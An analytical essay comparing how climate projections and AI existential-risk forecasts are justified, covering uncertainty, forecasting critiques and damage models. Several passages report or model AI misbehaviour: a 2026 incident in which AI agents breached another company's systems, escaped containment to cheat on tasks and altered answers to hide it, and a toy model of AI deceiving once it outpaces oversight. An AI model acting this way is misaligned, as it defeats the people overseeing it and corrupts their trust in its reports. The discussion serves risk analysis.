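# Consistent standards for acting on climate projections and AI risk forecasts

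## What climate projections and AI risk arguments consist of

Climate projections are estimates of how the climate would change if greenhouse gas emissions followed a stated path. Many run to 2100, and governments use them to set emissions targets or decide how high to build a sea wall. Arguments about AI risk also concern the future, usually with vaguer dates. The most serious arguments are that people could lose control of AI systems far more capable than today's, and that the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. In both cases, acting means spending money before anyone has observed the outcome.

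People often accept either climate projections or AI risk arguments and dismiss the other. A 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, quoted in *Attention on existential risk from AI*, argued that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority would distract from "more pressing matters", including climate change. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk, found five speakers who considered known threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons near-certain, or at least more credible than AI risk. Two others called AI doom speculation and thought it a mistake to put any probability on it. On forums about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, some contributors argue instead that a few hours' reading is enough to show that AI is an existential risk and climate change isn't.

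Whether any of these people are being inconsistent depends on which specific claims they accept and reject. "Climate change" and "AI risk" each cover a sequence of claims, and a person can sensibly believe the first three and doubt the fourth.

### The two chains

A link, here, is one step in the chain of claims from causes to harm, judged on its own evidence. The climate chain runs from emissions to concentrations of greenhouse gases in the air, then to warming, regional effects and damage. Economists have turned most of it into equations. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, sets out the most popular version, a model called DICE that the economist William Nordhaus first developed in 1992. It is an integrated assessment model, which means that it joins the economy, energy use and emissions, and in this case climate damage as well. Slightly simplified, it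 works like this:

- Emissions are economic output (Y) times the carbon released per unit of output (σ), less the share that policy removes (μ), plus emissions from land use: E = σ(1 − μ)Y + E_land.
- The carbon moves between the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean, and the model tracks how much stays in the air.
- The extra heating from that carbon is proportional to log₂(M/M₀), where M is the carbon in the air and M₀ the pre-industrial amount.
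- At a warming of T degrees, the economy keeps a fraction 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²) of its output and loses the rest.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, every doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount of heating, so climate scientists can quote a single figure, climate sensitivity, for the eventual warming from one doubling. Cai reports that in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, put its best estimate at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C.

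DICE has one global temperature and one global economy, so it omits the regional effects that a mayor worried about flooding needs to know. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) points out that scientists can project global mean temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in a particular watershed. Uncertainty also accumulates from one step to the next. *Influence of Global Climate Change on Chemical Fate and Bioaccumulation*, a study of how warming affects pollutants, describes large uncertainties at each transition that carry through to later steps.

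The AI chain starts with the chips, data and money used for training. More inputs give systems more capabilities. People then delegate tasks to those systems, along with the access and permissions the tasks need. Some systems act against instructions. Loss of control occurs when people cannot correct or stop this behavior, and on a large enough scale it would be a catastrophe.

AI risk has no equivalent of DICE that covers that whole route. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published AI risk scenarios tend to stay within one domain, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the path from hazard to harm. They also insist that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A high score on a hacking test can inform a risk estimate but can't replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*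 (2026) covers the middle of the path by listing three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so.

Most links in the climate chain are matters of degree, such as how much warming or damage occurs, while several links in the AI chain look more like yes-or-no events, which invites people to multiply their probabilities. If each of the five steps from computing inputs to catastrophe has an 80% chance given the one before, the whole chain has a probability of about 33%. At 50% a step, it is about 3%. The arithmetic is correct but easy to misuse. Someone can make the AI risk look negligible by splitting its chain into fifteen links and giving each a modest-sounding probability, while leaving the climate chain at three. Multiplying along one route also leaves out the others.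 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control that involves one system or many, by accident or on purpose, and each additional route adds to the total probability.

### Projections, scenarios and kinds of uncertainty

A projection describes what would follow if stated assumptions held. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2024) distinguishes projections from predictions on this basis. For example, the best estimate of warming by the end of the century is above 4°C under the highest of the four concentration pathways in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, but this does not indicate whether the world will follow that pathway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the length of time AI agents can work on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. A projection based on this trend is that the length would grow about 380-fold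 if the pace held for another five years.

A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future. Analysts use scenarios to explore consequences, usually without assigning them probabilities. One climate scenario, Fossil-fueled Development, specifies paths for population, productivity and carbon intensity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that people could grow attached to AI systems and remove the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. An AI scenario might start there and trace what the systems do afterward.

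Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a quantity in a model whose form people accept. Climate sensitivity is the standard climate example. In the AI projection above, the parameter is the doubling time. If it is ten months instead of seven, the projected increase over five years is 64-fold instead of 380-fold. Researchers can isolate this uncertainty fairly cleanly. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, a study of climate policy, held the warming from each trillion tonnes of carbon at its median of 1.8°C, let everything else vary, and checked how the recommended policy changed.

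Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model itself, including which processes it covers and how they connect. *Large model structural uncertainty in global projections of urban heat waves* compared the spread due to differences between climate models with the spread due to natural variability. For most of the world's urban areas, differences between models accounted for more than half of the total spread by the 2060s. The problem is starker in the AI case, because a model of one misaligned system evading its overseers omits the slower route described in the *Singapore Consensus*, where AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. More accurate estimates within that model would not reveal the omission.

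Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of outcomes. (The IPCC's definition adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes.) In climate projections, emissions over a century are deeply uncertain, and experts disagree even about whether to assign them probabilities. The IPCC assigned none to its 2000 emissions scenarios, on the ground that doing so would mislead. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* assigns probabilities using an ensemble, a large set of model runs that vary both emissions and the climate's response. It gives a median warming of 2.8°C in 2100 and a 5th to 95th percentile range of 1.7 to 4.2°C. The probability of losing control of AI is also deeply uncertain. Some experts think loss of control is implausible because AI will never have the necessary capabilities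 or because monitoring will catch bad behaviour, while others take extinction seriously. Experts also disagree about which capabilities loss of control would require.

Deep uncertainty affects climate projections as well as AI risk arguments. *Lost in Projection*, a 2026 study of climate risk assessments, calls climate change a prime example of it. In both cases, though, only some links in the chain of reasoning are deeply uncertain.

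### What consistency demands

A consistent person tests comparable links in the two arguments the same way, and uses the same rule in both fields to decide how to act on their beliefs. They may still reach different verdicts if the links differ in a way that bears on whether the claims are true or what anyone can do about them. For example, they might trust the link between carbon dioxide and warming because physics explains how the gas traps heat, but distrust the step from AI capabilities to loss of control because no comparable theory explains it. It would be inconsistent, however, to dismiss AI risk because experts can't agree on a probability while relying on emissions scenarios that have no probabilities.

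The rule for action is separate because people discount risks in two ways and switch between them. Discounting in belief means assigning a lower probability, while discounting in action means refusing to act at a given probability. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) explains that decision theory separates the two. In the orthodox version, a person's beliefs supply probabilities, their preferences supply values for the outcomes, and a rule picks the action with the best average result. Other rules exist, including one that compares actions by their worst outcomes and requires no probabilities. So two people can agree that a disaster has a 5% chance and still disagree about what to do, and new evidence about the disaster may not resolve their disagreement.

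Suppose a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would reliably prevent. Under the standard expected-value rule, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1%. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control of AI is 0.01% can therefore consistently decline such a precaution. But if someone thinks the chance is 5% and still declines, while buying flood protection with the same relative cost and odds, they need to explain the difference.

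*Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes directly from low confidence to dismissal, arguing that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores". Applied generally, this rule about action would rule out a good deal of climate planning. Projections of local rainfall extremes have low confidence. So does 4°C of warming, in a sense, because it sits just below the 95th percentile of the ten-million-member ensemble. Designing sea walls for it therefore means acting on a chance of a little over one in twenty. The opposite inference, from "we can't rule it out" to "it is likely", is no better.

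### "This has never happened before"

The most common objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe is probably that nothing like it has happened before. This objection is a good test of consistency because it applies equally to 4°C of warming. Earth was warmer than that tens of millions of years ago, but no human society has lived through it.

The statistical version of the objection relies on base rates. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not happened in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. After a hundred centuries without the event, the probability for the next century is just under 1%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a naive use of the rule puts human extinction at around 1% at most, and contrasts this with the man-made routes to extinction that now exist, including climate change and AI. The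 rule assumes that the trials are alike. Past centuries had neither industrial emissions on today's scale nor AI agents, so the lack of extinction in those centuries is weak evidence about a century that has both. This weakens the objection equally for climate and AI.

The objection is stronger against some links in the argument than others. On the climate side, it doesn't apply to emissions or rising concentrations, because both are already happening. It starts to apply at warming, because scientists have checked their models only against a cooler world. *New priorities for climate science and climate economics in the 2020s* states that the planet is heading for a "never before experienced state", and that confidence about it can come only from understanding the underlying processes. The objection is stronger for regional effects and strongest for damage, because no economy has ever operated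 at 4°C of warming. Cai reports that the economist Martin Weitzman thought DICE's damage formula implausibly mild at high temperatures and proposed a steeper one, under which 6°C of warming would halve economic output. There are no observations at 6°C to show which formula is right.

In the AI risk argument, growth in computing inputs, growth in capabilities and delegation have all happened. The evidence on behaviour against instructions changed during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the worrying capabilities as rudimentary, seen in specific laboratory settings and not consistently in deployment. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts working under a UN mandate, assessed the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control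 Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it, though Bengio co-chairs the panel, so the two accounts aren't independent. The panel's default reading is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practice. On either reading, behaviour against instructions has now happened.

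Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A loss lasting only a few days might meet that definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which the summer incident doesn't seem to satisfy, because people did stop the agents. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) calls such incidents a "real-world preview", which seems about right. If loss of control means that people cannot correct or stop the systems, it hasn't happened, and neither has the catastrophe that might follow. The panel doesn't predict a severe case, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence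 that AI systems will stay controllable.

The objection therefore applies mainly to the last steps of each argument. Someone who uses it against AI catastrophe has to accept it against damage at 4°C as well, or explain what closes the gap in the climate argument. Understanding the physics is a real answer for warming, but a much weaker one for damage, which depends on how farms, cities and governments respond.

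### Four combinations of verdict

Here, accepting a chain of reasoning means treating it as grounds for costly action now. Discounting it means declining to do so, either because one doubts the conclusion or because one's rule for when to act doesn't call for it. There are four possible positions: accept both chains, discount both, accept only the climate chain, or accept only the AI chain. Accepting only one requires a relevant difference between them. Treating both the same way also requires an argument, since doing so without examining the links in each chain is no more principled than choosing between them by taste.

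A person can accept both, and *ARCHES* leans that way by putting climate change and AI on the same list of routes to extinction.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student's essay, accepts climate warnings but discounts AI warnings, arguing that predictions of AI apocalypse resemble religious ones and that climate scientists' warnings do not. It still grants that AI is a risk but gives it a lower priority, a milder view than the Noema complaint about distraction.

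People who accept AI risk arguments but discount climate projections mostly accept the projected warming but doubt that the damage could ever reach extinction. Their disagreement with climate policy is therefore almost entirely about the last link in the argument, from damage to extinction. It also depends on a choice about whether a disaster short of extinction deserves the same effort.

Some people discount both climate projections and AI risk arguments. A column in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* cites Al Gore's forecast that Arctic summer ice would be gone by 2014 as a reason to doubt people who predict AI doom. One politician's bad forecast is weak evidence about either chain of reasoning, but the columnist holds both to the same test.

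## The case for trusting climate projections and discounting AI risk forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-developed case for discounting AI risk forecasts, though they wrote almost nothing about the climate. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is about estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind researchers producing such estimates or companies using them, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom because of estimates that have no solid basis. If they are right, and if climate projections do have a solid basis, a person can trust the projections and discount the forecasts without applying a double standard.

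### Three ways to support a probability

On their account, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, with a theory, or with personal judgement.

Induction means estimating the probability of a new event from a reference class, which is a set of past cases. A car insurer, for example, uses the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, so Narayanan and Kapoor treat the problem as a matter of degree. For a coin toss, past experience is an excellent guide. For car accidents, a different choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. A Greek exit from the euro is harder to estimate because no country had left by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggests treating it as another failed negotiation or another withdrawal from an international agreement. Extinction through AI is much harder still.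 People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but it's hard to see how any of them helps estimate whether someone will build a superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

Deduction needs a model that both sides trust, though it doesn't need past cases. In the essay's example, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and the rest of the man's behaviour follows from that. For AI, the nearest equivalents are estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need, which start from guesses about how much computing the brain does. Even if those guesses are right, the estimates bear on when such AI might arrive, not on whether people could control it.

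That leaves judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers", and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed forecasting expert ended up with estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 that were at least a hundredfold apart. More recent estimates also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with an expert estimate of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The two figures describe different outcomes, which is part of the problem. The institute now also collects estimates from AI models, since the best of them forecast nearly as accurately as top human forecasters. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this shouldn't help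 much, because even a better forecaster has to guess without a reference class or a theory.

### Asteroids, and how much of the climate chain resembles them

Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception, for asteroids, because they think the risk of a global catastrophe can be credibly estimated even though nobody has observed one. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, so they can model how often impacts of a given energy occur and extrapolate to larger ones. They can then use nuclear test data and physics to estimate what size would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The method works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical system, whereas AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it.

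The middle of the climate chain looks much like the asteroid case. How much carbon stays in the air and how much warming follows are physical questions, and scientists can extrapolate from measurements to answer them. Regional effects are physical too, though the projections are rougher. But emissions and damage, at the two ends of the chain, depend on what people do. On a strict reading, then, the exception covers only the middle of the chain, and both ends are in the same position as AI risk forecasts.

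Faulting climate projections for not assigning probabilities to emissions is probably too harsh, because emissions are what climate policy tries to change. A government can compare the projected warming on different emissions paths without knowing which one the world will take. By contrast, no one can yet calculate how much a given limit on computing power would reduce the chance of losing control of AI.

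The last step in the asteroid chain is also social, since whether people would survive a collapse of agriculture depends on food stocks, trade and government. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count this against the asteroid case, presumably because physics explains most of the steps leading to the harm. Physics also explains most of the steps for sea-level rise, where the harm from flooding is clear with very little economics, but it explains much less of the estimated economic damage at very high temperatures.

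Another difference, according to a reader commenting on the essay, is that climate projections have a reasonably clear no-mitigation baseline and AI risk forecasts don't. A forecast can guide action only if it describes what would happen without the action. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid on a collision course, the risk of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect it. Companies with no incentive to cut their emissions have no reason to care about them. AI companies, however, work on control for ordinary commercial reasons, because a system that does what its user wants is a better product. Any estimate of AI risk therefore assumes some amount of safety work, and nobody knows how much each forecaster had in mind.

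The reader concluded that this makes probabilities useless for AI, which seems too strong. Climate baselines aren't that clean either, since people also buy solar panels because they are cheap. A government considering an AI law needs to know what companies would do with and without the law, not what would happen in a world with no safety work. Forecasters could estimate the risk with the law and without it separately.

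### Telling a good forecaster from a cautious one

A forecaster with no reference class or theory can still ask for trust based on past results. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill in one area may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record wouldn't make anyone expect aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a mathematical argument, which is more surprising.

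Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows and reports every true probability. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%. F is the better forecaster. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G?

Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. There are two common ways to score the forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The calculation goes like this:

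- F and G follow different rules only for events with a true probability below ε. Those are a fraction ε of all events, or 1 in 100.
- On those events, F's average advantage is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score.
- Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks by another factor of ε, to ε²/4 and ε³/3. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.000025 and 0.00000033.
- Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this, with a variance of about 0.1. Over N forecasts, the noise in the average is √(0.1/N).
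- The noise has to be smaller than the advantage, so N has to exceed 0.1 divided by the square of the advantage. That comes to roughly 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

Since 1/ε is 100, the answers are 100⁴, or a hundred million forecasts, and 100⁶, or a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that systematic overestimation of rare risks is impossible to detect in practice. The enormous number of forecasts required depends on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, chance affects both scores equally on the 99% of events where they agree, so it cancels out when the scores are compared. The number of forecasts needed then grows only as 1/ε², and comes to around 100,000 under either score. A simpler check is to count how many of the events to which G gave exactly 1% actually happened. The count will be only about half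 what G's figure implies, and about a thousand of these forecasts would begin to show the discrepancy.

A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is even easier to catch. If 1% were right, the chance of 300 such forecasts in a row passing without an event would be only about 5%. But it is hard to find 300 forecasts that are relevant to extinction through AI. Forecasts of coups and epidemics don't qualify, for the same reason that forecasts of elections don't help with aliens. The calculation therefore adds less than it seems to, because the reference class is still missing. A climate scientist who gives a 5% chance to some unprecedented amount of warming has no record of such forecasts either, but can at least point to the physics.

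Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts tend to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned about existential risk. Scoring may add to this bias. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report a figure towards the high end of their range. Strictly, the best figure to report is the mean of that range, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people understand by a true belief.

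The median and the mean can differ a lot. Someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible has a median of 0.1% and a mean of about 3.4%. If the three figures really are equally plausible, the mean is the correct probability to use in an expected-value calculation.

### What the numbers are still good for

Forecasters have defended their estimates on more modest grounds. Everyone who makes policy relies on some view of the future, and those who don't express it in numbers usually use words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, favour policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", but they don't define how small that is. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases expressing likelihood, their answers varied widely. People also interpret numbers differently, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade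 Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which bewildered the experts.

Putting a number on a risk also limits which other numbers a person can consistently give. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the second person has little reason to change their mind, because they expected it. The first person's estimate of catastrophe could rise as much as a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, but anything higher would contradict their starting figures. Whoever is less surprised by events like this over several years has earned some trust, even though nobody can score their estimate of the catastrophe itself.

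Tracked estimates can be useful, as they were before the war in Ukraine. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this kind of forecast because invasions have a reference class, and they also approve of forecasting AI milestones, such as effects on employment. Estimates of AI catastrophe can usefully organise a discussion and show who is learning from events. But they don't establish that 10% is closer to the truth than one in a million, which a government would want to know before imposing a ban.

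### Who has to justify what

An unreliable estimate could be too low as easily as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor address this in a footnote. They argue that people who cite high estimates must justify them because they want laws that restrict freedom, while nobody uses low estimates to call for such laws.

This view rests on an argument about legitimacy. A person who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, but a government that acts on someone's odds does, because in a liberal democracy the state should restrict people only for reasons that reasonable citizens couldn't reject. The explanation matters more when a rule imposes large, uneven burdens. The argument's example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. It would impose a real sacrifice on the people and companies who benefit from those models, in return for protection against a danger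 they may not believe in. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the same authors, adds that California's attempt at an AI safety law provoked this reaction. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed it thought the government was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons.

The principle gives a mixed result for climate policy. A government that taxes carbon can explain how carbon dioxide warms the planet and show the measurements. But the right level of tax depends on estimates of damage and on how much weight to give people who aren't born yet, and reasonable people disagree about both. Few supporters of climate policy think the tax should wait until those disagreements are settled. They would say that untaxed emissions also impose warming on other people. Someone worried about AI can make the same reply, since unrestricted development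 exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, and the belief that this risk is small is controversial too. The legitimacy argument therefore favours climate policy over AI policy only to the extent that the evidence behind climate policy is better.

Another commenter noticed that the 2024 essay makes a forecast of its own, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This forecast has no reference class either. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that licences, export controls and bans on open models would leave fewer companies in the market. One flaw could then affect every product that relied on the same model, and only those companies' staff would have the access that safety research needs. These arguments are sensible but no more rigorous than the arguments for loss of control.

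Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. They favour policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including research funding, transparency rules for developers, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. They call the general approach resilience, which means preparing to limit harm that nobody predicted. They would also cautiously encourage open models and competition, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control and say governments should be ready to reverse course.

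*AI as Normal Technology* gives high priority to reducing uncertainty, because it compares catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2% reflected gaps in the measurements, which further observation filled. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no amount of observation now would settle it. The true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, and research could establish whether it is.

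This is a good argument for research, but it justifies waiting only if the research will finish before the harm occurs. Astronomers had seven years to study YR4. Climate sensitivity, like YR4's path, has a true value that scientists don't know exactly, and governments started cutting emissions without waiting to learn that value.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made a blunter version of the complaint about theory a year earlier. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* (2023) reproduces his remarks on the podcast EconTalk. He had asked well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, and found that some 20 years of discussion had not produced one. For COVID and climate change, there are many models that people can inspect, judge, and test against data.

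Some people replied that models did exist. Ajeya Cotra had estimated the computing power that transformative AI would need, Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly AI progress could speed up, David Roodman had modelled runaway economic growth, and Robin Hanson had worked on the economics of automation. But these models cover how AI might transform the economy, not whether people would then lose control of AI. To argue that they would, defenders pointed to simple game theory and philosophers' numbered arguments, which aren't what Cowen meant by testing against data.

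Another reply in the discussion of Cowen's challenge rejects the demand for a data-tested model. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built such a model showing that the descendants of chimpanzees threatened the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth would have won a fight, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate, yet the danger was real. This is a fair warning against treating a missing model as evidence of safety. But it doesn't help anyone tell which dangers are real, and nearly all the animals on other continents were no threat to sloths.

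Another participant did build a model, in which AI systems become better aligned with human aims for a while, then much worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee them. By the builder's account, Cowen thought it was cool but not actual evidence. In other words, equations are easy to write, and Cowen wanted ones that data could contradict. Models of warming meet that standard, but formulas for economic damage at 6°C have much the same weakness as the toy model.

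### A process or an event

Some people who trust climate warnings but distrust AI ones argue that climate change is a process, while AI doom is an event, like the end of the world in many religions. The resemblance to religion is weak evidence about AI, and people who work on climate policy have pointed out that environmentalism has an apocalyptic streak too. The contrast between a process and an event is more interesting, because a process provides feedback. As glaciers retreat and fire seasons lengthen, scientists can compare these changes with their projections, and governments can adjust. An event may give them nothing to check until it happens.

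Much of the contrast comes from comparing the intermediate predictions of climate science with the final outcome in AI risk forecasts. Many intermediate climate predictions have come true, but so have many predictions about the speed of AI progress, and the final predicted outcome has not occurred in either case.

An AI catastrophe may also take more steps than it seems to. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse the claim that humanity would have to pass several checkpoints first. People would have to build a superintelligent AI, hand over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and then fail to switch it off. They accept that choices made before such a system exists could prevent the disaster. They are much less confident in the later checkpoints, because a system far better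 than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around them.

If AI risk forecasts are right, a catastrophe would develop gradually up to a certain point and then more suddenly. A government that underestimates warming can tighten its policy later, though the delay does harm, but one that underestimates AI risk might not get a second chance. This makes AI forecasts harder to correct, which is a reason to trust them less. It also makes waiting for better forecasts more dangerous, so it is only a weak reason to ignore them.

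### How the argument has changed since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede that AI's technical capabilities are fairly predictable, but say its effects on society are not, and they warn policymakers against the "false comfort of prediction". Climate projections are similar, since warming is easier to project than the damage it causes. The concession also limits the original complaint to the later steps in AI risk forecasts, which go from capabilities to social effects.

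Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about those later links. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Yet in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined members of that group in publishing a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They also agreed that the normal-technology view will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people can do arrives and enters use within a decade.

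Narayanan and Kapoor now watch most closely for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that makes AI better. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until" something of that kind breaks the pattern of past technologies. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards it. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in the first tests, which the team plans to repeat regularly with newer models. Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged, in a passage that the Asterisk statement quotes, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

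## The case for taking AI risk seriously and discounting climate projections

Someone who worries about AI but not much about the climate might think that projections of warming are wrong, that estimates of the economic damage are too weak to act on, or that climate change is serious but unlikely to end civilisation. People often confuse these views, but only those who hold the first fully discount climate projections. Those who hold the second discount only a late step in the reasoning from emissions to damage. Most who hold the third accept the projections and partly rely on them.

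### Who makes each claim

Online comments that flatly reject climate physics are easy to find. One commenter on an article by Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn research, dismissed carbon dioxide as a trace gas that makes up only 0.35% of the atmosphere. The real figure is about 0.04%, but even that share traps a lot of heat.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and prominent critic of climate research, makes a narrower complaint about emissions. In *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke (2026) welcomes climate modellers' decision to retire their old worst-case emissions path and expects lower warming projections as a result. He adds that the change does not make cutting emissions easier. A climate projection is conditional on an emissions path, so an implausible path makes the projection less relevant but not false.

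Pielke also thinks the damage estimates are weak and has called for the retraction of several papers. But some people who want much stronger climate policy agree that the estimates are weak. *Recalibrating climate risk*, a report aimed at investors, criticizes economic models that put the loss from 3°C of warming as low as 2% of GDP. It attributes the low figures to smooth formulas that leave out tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. So a person who calls the estimates unreliable still has to explain why the true damage should be lower rather than higher.

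John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a book-length report written as research for *What We Owe the Future*, makes the best-known argument that climate change won't end civilisation. Halstead calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world and wants governments to spend more on it, but he ranks AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war higher.

### How economists estimate the damage

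Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) explains that to work out the cost of climate change, researchers have to estimate how an economy would develop with and without it. Adding up the bills from floods and heatwaves isn't enough. Heat kills people and slows workers, drought ruins harvests, and low rivers hold up cargo ships. Those losses then spread through prices, supply chains and insurance. Climate change also brings gains, such as lower heating bills and fewer deaths from cold. Some local losses cancel out globally, because a factory that leaves one region may open in another.

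Economists estimate the damage from climate change in two main ways. Bottom-up studies estimate each kind of harm separately and enter the results into a model of the economy. According to Halstead, recent ones put the damage from 4°C at about 5% of global GDP. Top-down studies look at how economic growth has changed with the weather and extrapolate to a warmer world, and some find a loss of about 25% at 4°C. They can pick up harms that nobody thought to list, which bottom-up studies miss, but they have to assume that the response to an unusually hot year is a good predictor of the effects of a permanently hotter climate.

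Top-down studies also disagree with each other, largely about how long the harm lasts. Suppose a degree of warming takes 1% off a country's output in the year it arrives. If this is a "level effect", the economy stays 1% smaller than it would have been and otherwise grows as before. If it is a "growth effect", the economy's growth rate stays one percentage point lower every year. A country that would have grown by 2% a year is then 39% poorer after 50 years than it would have been. Both versions fit the first year's data equally well, and the later years are noisy, so better measurements of the first-year loss can't remove this structural uncertainty.

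### The Kotz paper

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, tried to let the data settle how long the harm lasts. Their paper appeared in Nature and used 40 years of income and weather records from more than 1,600 regions. They compared each region with itself over time, so that permanent differences between, say, Norway and Nigeria wouldn't drive the result. For a single climate variable C, such as average temperature, the core of the method looks like this:

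growth in year t = β₀ΔC_t + β₁ΔC_(t−1) + … + β_LΔC_(t−L) + other factors

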